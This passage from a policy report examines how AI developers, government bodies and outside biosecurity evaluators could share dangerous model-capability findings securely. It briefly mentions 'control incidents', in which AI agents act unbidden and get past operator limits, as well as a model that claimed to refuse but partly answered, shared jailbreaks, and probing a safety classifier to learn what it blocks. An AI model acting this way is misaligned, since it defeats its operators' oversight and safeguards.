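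The framework that puts these steps into practice might go further, but few people can check. A White House official said it was complete by the August deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Three sources told Axios for *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) that the administration then went over it with the companies and decided not to publish it, so that only participating companies would know the details. CBS News reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the framework as a review of cyber capabilities and risks, which suggests it keeps to the order's limits. It is not publicly known how many models have gone through it.

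The word "voluntary" also needs some caution. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reported that, in the month of the order, OpenAI restricted its GPT-5.6 models to vetted organisations at the White House's request, which it had not planned to do. The government also briefly put export controls on two of Anthropic's models. Companies would have had both episodes in mind when deciding whether to submit a model.

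In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu criticised the arrangement because the NSA's director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. There were also no public criteria for becoming a trusted partner. She suggested that federally funded research centres, which already have secure buildings and don't depend on AI companies for money, should assess the standards, and that NIST should publish the criteria.

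Liu usefully distinguishes the tests from the criteria for partners. There are good reasons to keep the tests secret, but those reasons don't apply to the rules on who decides, how long a decision takes and who may see the result. Publishing these rules would let companies know what they were agreeing to without revealing anything about how to attack a computer.

### Gold Eagle

The clearinghouse has progressed more openly. On 14 July the White House (2026) announced it as Gold Eagle, run by the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security through CISA, and said it had already begun taking in and prioritising vulnerabilities.

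Gold Eagle deals with duplicate and trivial reports of software flaws, a problem that AI has made much worse. If three companies use AI models to search the same hospital software, each might find the same serious flaw in the same week, along with 200 others. The software's maker would receive three reports of the serious flaw, and might spend days on trivial ones before reaching it. Gold Eagle is supposed to merge the duplicates, check that the flaw is real and decide how urgent it is. It then reports the flaw to the maker through VINCE, a Carnegie Mellon University platform that the agency already used for this purpose, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026).

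Gold Eagle handles reports of AI-discovered flaws in bulk, while people who find flaws by traditional means still report them directly through VINCE. Companies under attack use the existing channels for reporting incidents. CISA and the Treasury launched Gold Eagle's software in August, according to *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026).

Experts told Geller (2026), for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, that the government's claims about Gold Eagle were overblown but that the programme could help organisations decide what to fix first. Consumer Finance Monitor's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026) noted that at launch it was unclear how companies would join or how the government would protect information about the flaws they reported. A collection of unrepaired flaws in banks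 and power stations would be an obvious target for spies. The White House announcement gave no figures for flaws received or repaired, so it is too early to say whether Gold Eagle will avoid the decline that Automated Indicator Sharing suffered.

Gold Eagle, unlike the clearinghouse O'Brien and colleagues proposed, collects reports of flaws that AI models have found in other people's software, so a company would have no reason to send it the capability finding.

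The flaw that Microsoft's researchers found in DNA screening software is a borderline case. A similar report might qualify, but reviewers would need to understand proteins to see why it was urgent.

### Incident notices and the September accord

In October 2026 CAISI, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for "control incidents", in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and gets past the limits its operator set. Under the practices, developers should report these incidents and near misses to CAISI and the NSA's AI security centre, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

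This request comes closer to sharing than to incident reporting because it includes near misses. It still wouldn't cover the capability finding, because the model in that trial did exactly what the volunteers asked, and the concern was how well it performed.

The six companies that signed the White House accord in September promised internal controls that monitor models for biosecurity and chemical threats, as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes. At a meeting on 3 December, they agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have board committees review compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The results go to each company's own directors and auditors. The published milestones don't require anyone to tell the government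 if an auditor finds that a company overlooked a dangerous biology result.

### Compulsory reports

Laws also require developers to send some information to officials. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The European Union's code of practice is voluntary, but it gives developers a recognised way to meet binding duties under the AI Act.

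| Rule | What officials receive in confidence | Whether they may pass it on |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Notices of critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days, and regular summaries of catastrophic risks from a company's own use of its models | Incident notices may go to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government, once officials have considered trade secrets and security |
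| RAISE Act | Notices of safety incidents, within 72 hours | Untested, since the law is not yet in force; it largely follows California's |
| EU code of practice | A report on each of the most powerful models, normally before release, and notices of serious incidents | EU officials must keep it confidential; they may exchange it with foreign regulators that have agreed to do the same |

An uplift trial is not an incident under SB 53, because it involves no injury or loss of control of the model. The company might include the finding in its summary of risks from internal use, but only if it thought its own staff's use of the model was risky. A developer that follows the European code would have to include the finding in its report, because the code always requires developers to assess chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and to explain their tests and safeguards.

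The EU imposes the strongest duty to report a biological capability to a government, although most leading developers are American. Congress may change that. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Representative Lori Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act to expand the reporting of safety incidents. But a wider duty to report incidents would still not cover a dangerous result from a test in which nothing went wrong.

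### Where a biological finding would go

The table sorts the channels by whether they would carry the capability finding.

| Channel | Status in late 2026 | Would it carry the capability finding? |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI testing agreements | Five developers; no permanent director | Yes, if the company reports it or CAISI's own tests reveal it |
| UK AISI testing | Active, by agreement with each developer | Yes, on the same conditions |
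| NNSA classifier | In use at Anthropic | No, nuclear only |
| CISA playbook | Published, voluntary | No, limited to cybersecurity |
| AI-ISAC | A draft memo in February; later progress unclear | Probably not, since the plan concerns security threats |
| Review under the June order | Framework complete but unpublished | Not by design, since the tests measure cyber capabilities |
| Gold Eagle | Receiving reports | No, software flaws only |
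| EU code of practice | Applies to developers that signed it | Yes, in the report on the model |

If the company takes the finding to CAISI six weeks before release, CAISI can test the model with its safeguards off, ask specialists elsewhere in government whether the step matters, and advise the company on what to block. If CAISI suspects that a rival's model has the same ability, it can run the same test on that model under a separate agreement, without revealing what prompted the test. CAISI could therefore pass findings between companies, even though each agreement is with a single developer.

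It is unclear whether CAISI uses one company's findings when testing another's model. It would need permission, and the agreements that would show whether it has permission are unpublished. It would also need enough biologists and stable leadership. The announced agreements don't include Amazon, Meta or Nvidia, or any of the university groups that build biological models. A university group with a finding to share might have to phone someone at CAISI without knowing whether anything would come of it.

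Current arrangements fall furthest short of the Johns Hopkins proposal in who hears about a biological finding. The Center wanted recurring meetings where several developers, officials and outside biologists could discuss sensitive risks. Gold Eagle brings many organisations into one system, but only for software. The testing agreements cover biology, but the discussion is between one developer and one institute, and an outside virologist takes part only if one of them invites her. CAISI's consortium also brings many organisations together, and one of its task groups commented on the October practices, but giving feedback on public guidance is much safer than discussing how an unreleased model helps with pathogens.

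Other parts of the proposal have made more progress. The draft guidance on uplift is a step towards the common testing standards the Center asked for. The nuclear classifier shows that officials can pass on their priorities without briefing every engineer on classified intelligence, though only for one company and one kind of weapon so far. Gold Eagle shows that the government will host a clearinghouse when it is worried enough.

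Building on CAISI's agreements would be a better way to close the gap than adding biology to Gold Eagle, because Gold Eagle's staff work to get software patched quickly and the capability finding can't be patched. Officials could add the missing developers to the agreements and settle in advance when a finding about one model may lead to a test of another. This wouldn't require a new law, but they would need to persuade each company that its results would not help a competitor.

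## What outside biosecurity experts contribute, and what they may see

Some outside biosecurity experts test unreleased models as contracted evaluators. Others convene meetings of companies, officials and scientists, or criticise the companies using only published material. An expert's role largely determines how much she sees and how much she may repeat.

### What the experts know

People who have grown viruses in a laboratory know which steps beginners usually fail at, so they can tell a company which routes to harm are realistic enough to test. They also write better test questions. SecureBio, an American biosecurity non-profit, built its Virology Capabilities Test from 322 questions about practical laboratory work, with original photographs and microscope images. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) supported the project, and the questions are available to safety teams, regulators and academic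 researchers, according to the forum's *Latest from the FMF*.

Experts may be most useful for judging whether a result matters. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes a version of OpenAI's model without safeguards that set a new high score on one worrying task. The score alone would have been more alarming, but SecureBio's scientists recognised the model's method as already known and inconvenient for an attacker to carry out.

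### The contracted evaluator

SecureBio had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for one week in April 2026, before its release and with the company's biology filters switched off. Three of its scientists, with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience, spent about 22 hours questioning the model. SecureBio reported that the model sometimes announced a refusal and then supplied part of the answer, which would not have shown up in a simple count of refusals. The testers had not systematically tried to jailbreak the model, so they could not say whether its safeguards would stop a determined user.

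An evaluator that depends on developers for access has an obvious reason to be polite about them. SecureBio has published rules meant to limit this pressure:

- It sometimes asks companies to cover its costs, but never accepts funding that depends on the results, and it discloses who paid.
- A developer sees the report before publication and may point out confidential business information for removal. It may not remove unfavourable findings.
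- SecureBio removes hazardous details itself, and tells readers if the omissions materially affect its conclusions.
- It keeps some test questions entirely private, so that it can check whether a model has merely learned the others.

There is some evidence that the rules work. After the limited release of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, SecureBio reported that the model had refused only 66 per cent of high-risk biology prompts, while the best models refuse more than 90 per cent. SecureBio published this result even though it reflected poorly on OpenAI.

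SecureBio is still not fully independent. Mueller and Donoughe (2026), two of its directors, wrote in *SecureBio AI* that the organization licenses its tests to several leading developers and has received multiple grants from the FMF. It has also given developers lists of dangerous topics to filter out of their training data, so it helps build some of the safeguards that it may later assess. A multi-year grant from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, makes it less dependent on the companies.

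Governments also hire outside biosecurity experts. SecureBio has a biology contract with CAISI. SecureBio (2026) announced that it also belongs to a consortium that will spend three years developing tests for the European Commission's AI Office. The consortium's leader, FAR.AI, has promised the Commission threat scenarios, red-teaming and regular briefings, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*.

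This makes SecureBio an informal link between parties that seldom meet. Its staff can tell whether the capability finding is unusual, because they compare each new model with earlier ones from several companies. However, its contracts are not public, so outsiders don't know whether it could warn a second developer. So many clients use SecureBio's experts that if their idea of a realistic threat is wrong, the companies and the officials checking them may all make the same mistake.

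### The convenor

The AIxBio Global Forum has many of the members one would want in a sharing forum for biology. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological security, convened its first meeting in 2024. Its more than 25 members include people from Google DeepMind, RAND, the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience and the Tianjin University Center for Biosafety Research and Strategy, as well as experts from India, Nigeria and Jordan, according to NTI's *AIxBio Global Forum*.

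Two working groups prepare material for the full Forum, one on biological design tools and the other on evaluations, risk assessment and watching for new developments. More than 50 experts attended their first sessions in autumn 2024. Nikki Teran, a consultant to NTI, reported that the design-tools group had discussed what a tool should record about how people use it. These records could later help a DNA company judge a suspicious order. Members were also to tell each other about current projects and best practices.

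The Forum's public output consists of general statements, recommendations and regular surveys of new technology, and NTI has not described any channel for restricted findings. *AIxBio Global Forum Structure and Goals*, a 2024 NTI white paper, warned that discussing worrying model outputs or the details of safeguards could create information hazards, and that developers might regard their safeguards as trade secrets. The Forum's early meetings were supposed to agree on how to handle such material, but NTI has not published any rules they may have agreed on.

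A newer working group, which NTI set up with the Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI, brings together evaluators from China, the European Union, Britain and the United States. It will compare published testing methods and recommend what every report of a biology test should include. This is useful because two laboratories can get different scores from the same model by setting up the test differently. Such a group could not safely do much more, because neither the Chinese nor the American government would want the two countries' evaluators to exchange the results of tests on unreleased models.

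### The critic

Critics without privileged access can still learn a good deal from what companies publish. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* compares developers' reports with a common reporting standard and recommends more openness where they give little detail. Critics can object to specific omissions, such as a company's failure to explain how it ran a test.

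People without access to AI companies' unpublished tests can still have relevant expertise. Stephen Turner, a data scientist at the University of Virginia, has spent about 15 years in and around biodefence, many of them at Signature Science, the contractor that now has an agreement with CAISI. His review of the field, *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026), examines how far biosecurity tests are from estimating real-world risk. Someone in his position can explain why a published test measures the wrong thing, but can't tell whether a company's unpublished tests are any better.

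### What workshop participants found missing

On 12 June 2025 more than 50 people from universities, companies and government met in Washington to discuss AI and biological risk. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) summarises their discussion, which the Future of Life Institute helped to fund. They complained mainly that testing lagged behind the models. One participant observed that research shaping policy in 2025 had come out in 2024 and used models made in 2022. Participants also wanted better evidence on uplift, and lasting channels for government, industry and scientists to share technical information.

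Several participants suggested publishing the findings of uplift studies, for democratic accountability, and sharing the sensitive details with selected people through protected channels. The Federation drew up five policy options after the meeting, including a rapid testing programme and stronger DNA screening, but none would specifically create those channels. The summary doesn't record how many participants supported each idea, so it is better evidence of what experts found lacking than of what they agreed to build.

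### A sensitive trial that reached print

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) shows how findings might be made public while details stay protected. It reports the largest public trial of whether chatbots help beginners with the laboratory skills needed to make a virus.

The research non-profit Active Site recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The models ran without their safety classifiers. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Their only training was in safety and, beforehand, in how to use a chatbot. The scientists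 who assessed their samples did not know which group had produced them.

The five tasks used low-risk materials, including a virus that does not cause disease. Three of them, marked with an asterisk, formed the core of the trial. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates:

| Task | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring very small volumes | 82% | 78% |
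| Keeping human cells alive* | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling pieces of DNA* | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the harmless virus* | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

Only four people with AI and five without it completed all three core tasks, and no difference between the groups was statistically significant. The AI group got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the team tracked. When the researchers pooled the data, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

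The trial was too small to settle the question. The team had planned for about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish. Because so few did, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The results make a very large benefit from mid-2025 models unlikely but do not rule out a moderate one, and they cannot show what later models would do. Active Site has planned a new study for 2026, according to *Active Site*, a page from MATS, a research training programme.

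The FMF, the Packard Foundation and Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics, paid for the trial. The FMF had announced beforehand that an independent board of biosafety and national security experts would review all the results and control their release. The board had ten members, including one from the FMF and one from Sentinel Bio, so it was not entirely independent of the funders. It assessed the risks of publishing and authorised publication.

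Some other people probably learned the results before the public did. The Forecasting Research Institute had asked 77 forecasters and experts to predict the outcome, and three months later it told 65 of them the result and questioned them again. Staff at all six FMF member companies helped with the trial's design or operations, but it is unclear whether they saw the results early.

Hong and colleagues published the main results, the design, the analysis plan and the code, but the public files they list don't include the participants' chat logs or laboratory notebooks. The reason could be biosecurity, the participants' privacy or the work of preparing the files. Outsiders can check the statistical methods but can't read the conversations to see where a model gave good advice.

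For this one study, the board did much of what the Johns Hopkins Center wanted from a permanent forum. According to Active Site, the board's members came from universities, biosecurity and government, and the head of the developers' organisation sat with them. They discussed a sensitive result before release and decided what to do with it.

But the result was reassuring, so nobody knows whether the board would have released an alarming one. If boards hold back mainly bad news, the published record will be misleading. Suppose three of ten trials find large uplift, and boards release all seven reassuring results but only one of the alarming ones. The public will see one alarming result in eight, or 12.5 per cent, when the true share is 30 per cent.

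### How good the experts' judgement was

The predictions are also a rare test of expert judgement. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues compared the predictions of 17 virologists, 30 biosecurity experts and 30 "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects).

The typical virologist expected 30 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to complete the core tasks. The superforecasters predicted 8 and 16 per cent, much closer to the actual results of 7 and 5 per cent. The groups were small and the differences between them uncertain, but the virologists clearly overestimated what beginners could do, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work was to learn.

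This weakens the case for relying only on a virologist to judge whether the capability finding matters. She is still the right person to judge whether a model's answer is correct, but a trial is better at showing whether a beginner could use it. After learning the results, 26 of the 65 people who replied lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, while nine raised it. Their estimates also moved closer together, but they had seen each other's forecasts as well as the results, so it isn't clear which caused this. Either explanation would support having a forum.

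### The dilemma of access

An expert can inform the public about a hidden danger only if she has seen the evidence and is free to talk about it, and companies rarely allow both. A contracted evaluator sees the unreleased model but needs the developer's goodwill to see the next one, and secrecy limits what she can report. A critic such as Turner can write what he likes, but the company decides what information he gets. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), evaluators described an imbalance of power and possible conflicts of interest.

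In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access much like an employee's, and METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so evaluators should examine the unpublished material and share their reasoned conclusions. It adds that evaluators should hold no equity in the company. Aswad's *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (2026) questions whether this approach would create meaningful oversight. Anthropic still chose the evaluators, and critics who doubt METR's conclusions can't check the evidence behind them.

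### Remedies and what they cost

Public funding would free evaluators from depending on the companies they assess. According to METR (2026), the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year to set up and run. METR suggested repeating such trials every six months, which would cost $3.8 million a year, more than a third of CAISI's annual budget. CAISI's agreement with Signature Science is capped at $3 million (Intelligence Community News, *NIST CAISI awards Signature Science BOA*), enough for only one trial of that size. Public funding also doesn't give evaluators access to a model, and a government can be as secretive as a company.

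A plan published by Tech Policy Press would have developers pay into a common fund for independent assessments, with the FMF helping to start it. No single company could then punish an evaluator by withholding payment. But the companies would still be paying as a group, so someone else would have to choose the evaluators.

*Publication rights* would cost taxpayers almost nothing. The evaluator's contract would guarantee her right to publish her conclusions, as SecureBio's rules already provide. Developers would lose some control over bad news, and might respond by inviting fewer evaluators or showing them less. A report could also reveal too much. Canada's AI safety institute has argued for disclosing a test's purpose and method while withholding hazardous datasets and jailbreak details, according to a summary by UK AISI.

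*Cleared expert panels* would let biologists with security clearances examine the evidence, including the intelligence behind the government warning. The panel could tell the public whether it agreed with the company's assessment of the risk. Requiring clearances would exclude many foreign scientists, and the members could not fully explain their conclusion. For material that is sensitive but not classified, vetted access like the IBBIS tiers would admit more people but could lead to more leaks.

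Publication rights are the best place to start for the capability finding, provided both sides agree on them before the trial begins. The company and the evaluator could promise to publish the overall level of risk and the evaluator's opinion of it whatever the result, and to share the particular step and the transcripts only with a vetted panel. The company would then be committing to publish before it knew how bad the result was. Some companies will refuse, and a government that wanted the information badly enough would have to make these terms a condition of something they need, such as a public contract.

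## Keeping shared material secure

If each of *n* recipients has an independent chance *p* of leaking a document, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 1 per cent, that is about 10 per cent for ten recipients and 39 per cent for fifty. If each person instead has a 1 per cent chance of leaking the document in each year they keep it, ten people who keep it for five years create the same risk as fifty who keep it for one. A forum can therefore reduce the risk by deleting old files as well as by inviting fewer people.

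The formula treats all recipients as equally careful, but they won't be, and a spy would look for the least careful one. Suppose nine of the ten have a 1 per cent chance of leaking and the tenth has a 20 per cent chance. The chance of a leak rises to 27 per cent, and removing the tenth person brings it down to about 9 per cent.

It also assumes that leaks have separate causes. If fifty members read findings through the same website, a hacker who breaks into it could take every finding the forum has stored, however careful the members are. A 5 per cent chance of such a break-in would raise the total chance of a leak from 39 to only about 43 per cent, but the damage would be far worse than that caused by a careless member, who might lose one document.

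OpenAI has already had trouble with a central store. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, the company kept most of its code in one place, where anybody with access could see details of sensitive projects unrelated to their own work. The store's size may once have deterred intruders, but AI agents can now search it for them. In July 2026, three researchers from the security company Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to break into OpenAI employees' accounts and reach the store. OpenAI replied that it kept much of its most sensitive work in separate, strictly controlled stores.

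Anthropic has had a break-in as well. The security company Cathedral Systems claimed in October to have reached internal channels where staff discussed sensitive details of models, though Anthropic said the exposed data included business contacts and basic account records. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that the companies are now hiring from US intelligence to defend themselves against foreign states. A forum that collected biology results from six of these companies would probably have less money for security than any one of them.

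The forum could avoid much of this danger by storing only an index. An entry might record, for example, that a company had run a virology trial in May and whom to ask about it, while the company kept the results. Members would have to wait for the company to answer, and the company could refuse.

### Labels and need-to-know lists

The easiest control to apply is a label, such as the red, amber, green and clear markings on the Financial Services ISAC's alerts. A British government centre created this system, the Traffic Light Protocol, in 1999, according to SecurityWeek. FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, the current standard from an international association of incident response teams, requires recipients to get the source's explicit permission before sharing material more widely than the label allows. Labels prevent honest mistakes but don't stop theft, and the standard sets no rules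 on encryption.

Two of its definitions could mislead a forum that deals with biology. An amber label lets recipients inform their clients where necessary, and for a team with national responsibilities "clients" includes stakeholders and constituents. A company that sent the capability finding to a government agency labelled amber might unintentionally allow the agency to tell many other organisations. It should use "amber+strict", which keeps the information inside the agency. A green label allows sharing within a "community". If nobody defines the community, it means cybersecurity and defence by default, which is a large group of people who mostly know nothing about biological viruses.

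The no-attribution rule at the 2023 Johns Hopkins meeting protected speakers but let everyone repeat what they heard. That is fine for opinions about policy but dangerous for a method of eliciting hazardous answers. A forum would need this kind of rule and also one that restricts what participants can repeat.

People also stop noticing labels that appear on everything. The US government marks sensitive but unclassified material as "controlled unclassified information", the kind of control the NNSA used for the warning signs it gave Anthropic. In MITRE's *Fast-Tracking Acquisition Security Transformation (FAST) Study Report* (2026), a company described a Pentagon contracting office that told staff to mark nearly all outgoing email this way. Other companies said officials had sent them such material unencrypted or unmarked. These accounts come from contractors, who would like lighter rules,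 but they are still a reason to agree on handling rules with the government before sending it anything.

A need-to-know list names the people who may open a document, which prevents the casual browsing that OpenAI's shared store allowed. The forum can also log each reader and give every recipient a slightly different copy so that it can trace a leak. However, somebody has to decide who needs to know before anyone fully understands the finding. If the list for a jailbreak includes only software engineers, nobody on it may realise that one of the model's answers is a serious biological hazard.

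### Clearances and secure rooms

A security clearance is a government's decision that it can trust someone with secrets, made after checking their history for things like debts and foreign ties. Requiring one reduces the chance of admitting a spy or someone a spy could blackmail.

In September 2026, contractors' employees waited an average of 243 days for a first Top Secret clearance and 197 days for a Secret one, according to figures from defence officials that ClearanceJobs reported. For Top Secret, the investigation took 97 days and the decision took 126, so hiring more investigators would shorten a stage that accounts for less than half of the wait.

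Much of the data the US government published on security clearance times for 2020 to 2024 understated the wait, according to GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office. The report also found that 86 per cent of the official timeliness figures it analysed were inaccurate. Official statistics have also traditionally counted only the fastest 90 per cent of cases. On that basis, the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* put investigations for the highest-risk posts at 60 days. It also showed that pending investigations rose from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 by the summer.

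The Council estimated that about 80 per cent of workers could start before the final decision, though only around half of agencies had supplied data. Workers who can start early do not necessarily have access to classified files.

The employer may need approval too. Jones, in *Getting a Facility Clearance*, quotes the rule that a company may not apply on its own behalf, so an agency or an existing contractor has to sponsor it. The responsible agency returns 67 per cent of applications as incomplete. Companies told MITRE that approval of a secure room took several months to more than a year, and that a review of foreign ownership commonly took at least 40 weeks. That review could matter to AI companies that have taken money from Gulf state funds.

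None of these processes would finish within the six weeks the company has in the capability finding, so a forum has to get its people cleared before it needs them. It can avoid most of the building work by borrowing secure government rooms, and MITRE recommended that the Pentagon provide more of them for shared use. Large companies with existing defence contracts have a head start, while a university group that has built a biological model probably has no sponsor or secure room.

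Clearances also do little to prevent carelessness. *815 Security Violations, 1,032 Open Vulnerabilities*, an unofficial summary of US agency data, reports that 58.9 per cent of violations at cleared contractors in the 2025 fiscal year were "data spills", in which classified information ended up on an ordinary computer system. Only 6.5 per cent involved an access breach or unauthorised disclosure. The figures probably understate deliberate theft, because contractors reported most of the violations themselves and spies would not report their own. Even so, a forum that vetted its members thoroughly but let them discuss findings by ordinary email would address only the smaller part of the known problem.

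### Classification and nuclear weapons data

Classification restricts information to people who have a clearance and need it, and can make leaking it a crime. The United States classifies information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, depending on how much damage its disclosure could do to national security.

Officials can't ordinarily classify the results of a company's own tests, because the executive order on classification covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls. They can classify what they add, however, so if they compare a finding about a model's capabilities with intelligence about a hostile group, their assessment may be classified and the company's engineers may not be allowed to read it.

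The review of cyber capabilities under the June order already has this problem. Because the tests are classified, developers will probably have to ask the government whether their models qualify, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*. CBS News reported that Sam Altman told Axios OpenAI had submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive", but outsiders can't check that.

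Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about the design or manufacture of nuclear weapons is "Restricted Data" from the moment it exists, whoever produces it and even if no official has classified it. If a chatbot worked out part of a weapon design from public physics, the answer could be Restricted Data on the company's servers, and most of the company's staff would not be allowed to assess it. That is why Anthropic needed the NNSA to do the testing for its nuclear classifier.

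Biology has no equivalent of the nuclear secrecy law, and copying that law would be a mistake because so much research on pathogens is legitimate. If dangerous biological knowledge were secret from the moment it was created, a doctoral student could break the law partway through an experiment. Protecting companies' biological findings will therefore depend mostly on contracts and confidentiality agreements, which carry weaker penalties but can cover people without clearances.

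### Ways to share less

A forum can also withhold the most dangerous material, but each way of doing so removes something the recipient could otherwise check.

A company might send a summary of the capability finding instead of the transcripts. A virologist reading it would learn that volunteers with the model did much better, but couldn't check whether the model's advice was correct or whether the graders scored it properly. She could check some of this by reading a random sample of the transcripts under supervision. If the graders made mistakes in 10 per cent of the transcripts, a sample of 20 would have an 88 per cent chance of containing at least one of those transcripts, since 1 − 0.9²⁰ is about 0.88. She has to choose the sample herself so that the company can't pick favourable transcripts.

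A classifier can stand in for the secret examples behind it, as in Anthropic's work with the NNSA. The company that runs it can see which conversations it flags but can't check whether the list of dangers it is based on is complete or sensible. Sharing the classifier also carries some risk, because someone who can query it without limit can gradually work out what it blocks.

A filter like this would be harder to build for the outputs of biological models. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security pointed out that the filter would need a large reference database of dangerous biology, which would itself be hazardous. The models also generate new sequences that no database contains, so the filter would need a tool for predicting which of them are dangerous, and an attacker could use the same tool to find dangerous sequences. The Center suggested research on filters that screen the user's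 request instead, which would avoid the worst of these problems but miss a dangerous output from an innocent-looking prompt.

An outside expert could also *run her test on the company's premises*. The model and the transcripts would stay there, and she would leave with only her conclusions. She couldn't repeat the test or show the evidence to a colleague, and she couldn't be sure that the company would release the same model she tested. The company could give her a digital fingerprint of the model's files that day to compare with the released version, although someone would need access to both. The secrecy of her questions would also be at risk, because a company that recorded them could train its next model to answer them harmlessly.

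With *hashed matching*, two parties compare lists without revealing them. A hash function turns data into a short fingerprint that is hard to reverse. Two companies could fingerprint the email addresses of suspicious customers and compare the fingerprints to learn which addresses are on both lists. A match doesn't show whether the other company had good reason to suspect that customer.

Fingerprints protect data only when an attacker can't guess what the data might be. There are 4²⁰ possible DNA sequences of 20 letters, about 1.1 trillion. A computer that makes 10 billion fingerprints a second could try them all in under two minutes. There are too many longer sequences to try them all, but an attacker could fingerprint the genomes in public databases and see which match the secret list.

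*Encrypted matching* is better because every comparison needs the list holder's cooperation, so the holder can limit the number of guesses. SecureDNA, a Swiss non-profit, designed its system for screening DNA orders along these lines, so that it doesn't read the orders and the DNA companies don't read its list. A company that receives a warning therefore has to ask SecureDNA whether the list entry is a mistake.

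Neither kind of matching would help much with the shared jailbreak. Changing one word of the prompt changes its fingerprint completely, and engineers need the actual wording to build a filter that catches variations. A classifier or a list of warning signs suits the government warning, since developers can act on either without seeing the underlying intelligence. A summary combined with an on-site test best suits the capability finding.

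### Sharing across borders

AI laboratories employ many foreign citizens, and American clearances are generally open only to US citizens. A forum that required clearances for everything could exclude part of a safety team from its meetings, including the person who ran the trial under discussion.

Recent cases support the concern about foreign espionage. In October 2026 US agents arrested a Saudi engineer at OpenAI and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. NDTV reported that he had been in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him, and that he had used an internal AI tool to look up executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. In January a jury convicted a former Google employee of stealing AI secrets for China. But screening by nationality is a poor substitute for restricting access to named readers. A named list would have limited what either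 man could reach, and it would also restrict disloyal citizens, whom a ban on foreigners would miss.

Under US export rules, giving controlled technical information to a foreign citizen counts as an export to that person's country, even if it happens inside the United States. There are exceptions for permanent residents and some refugees. The controls cover technology for producing certain pathogens. The result of an uplift trial would probably fall outside them, but a transcript with detailed laboratory instructions might be covered. The government can take up to 90 days to decide on a licence, more than twice the time the company has before release.

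The American rules largely exempt published information, so a company might need a licence to show a transcript to one vetted British virologist but not to publish it. Other countries may require a licence even for publication, as the Dutch government did for Ron Fouchier's bird flu paper. A forum with members in several countries would need legal advice on each country's rules, preferably before it had anything to share.

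Allied governments also protect secrets differently. Britain has used the levels Official, Secret and Top Secret since 2014, so the American "Confidential" has no exact counterpart. A clearance in one country doesn't automatically give access in the other. An American document may be marked as closed to all foreigners, and a government that receives a secret from another normally has to ask before passing it to a third. Britain and the United States exchange nuclear weapons data under a treaty signed in 1958. The 2024 memorandum between their AI institutes is much less formal and doesn't override laws on secrecy or exports.

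For the capability finding, the simplest approach is for the company to tell both institutes at the same time. If it tells only CAISI and officials there add intelligence, the British institute may wait months for a version it can read. Sending each institute a separate message avoids this delay, as long as the company's lawyers have checked the export rules.

### The capability finding in tiers

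The Frontier Model Forum's tiers sort information by audience. A forum could also set a deadline for each part of a finding, so that urgent facts move quickly while the dangerous details reach very few people. The illustrative numbers below count only people outside the company, each of whom is assumed to have a 1 per cent chance of leaking.

| What they learn | Who learns it | Deadline | In what form | Chance of a leak |
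|---|---|---|---|---|
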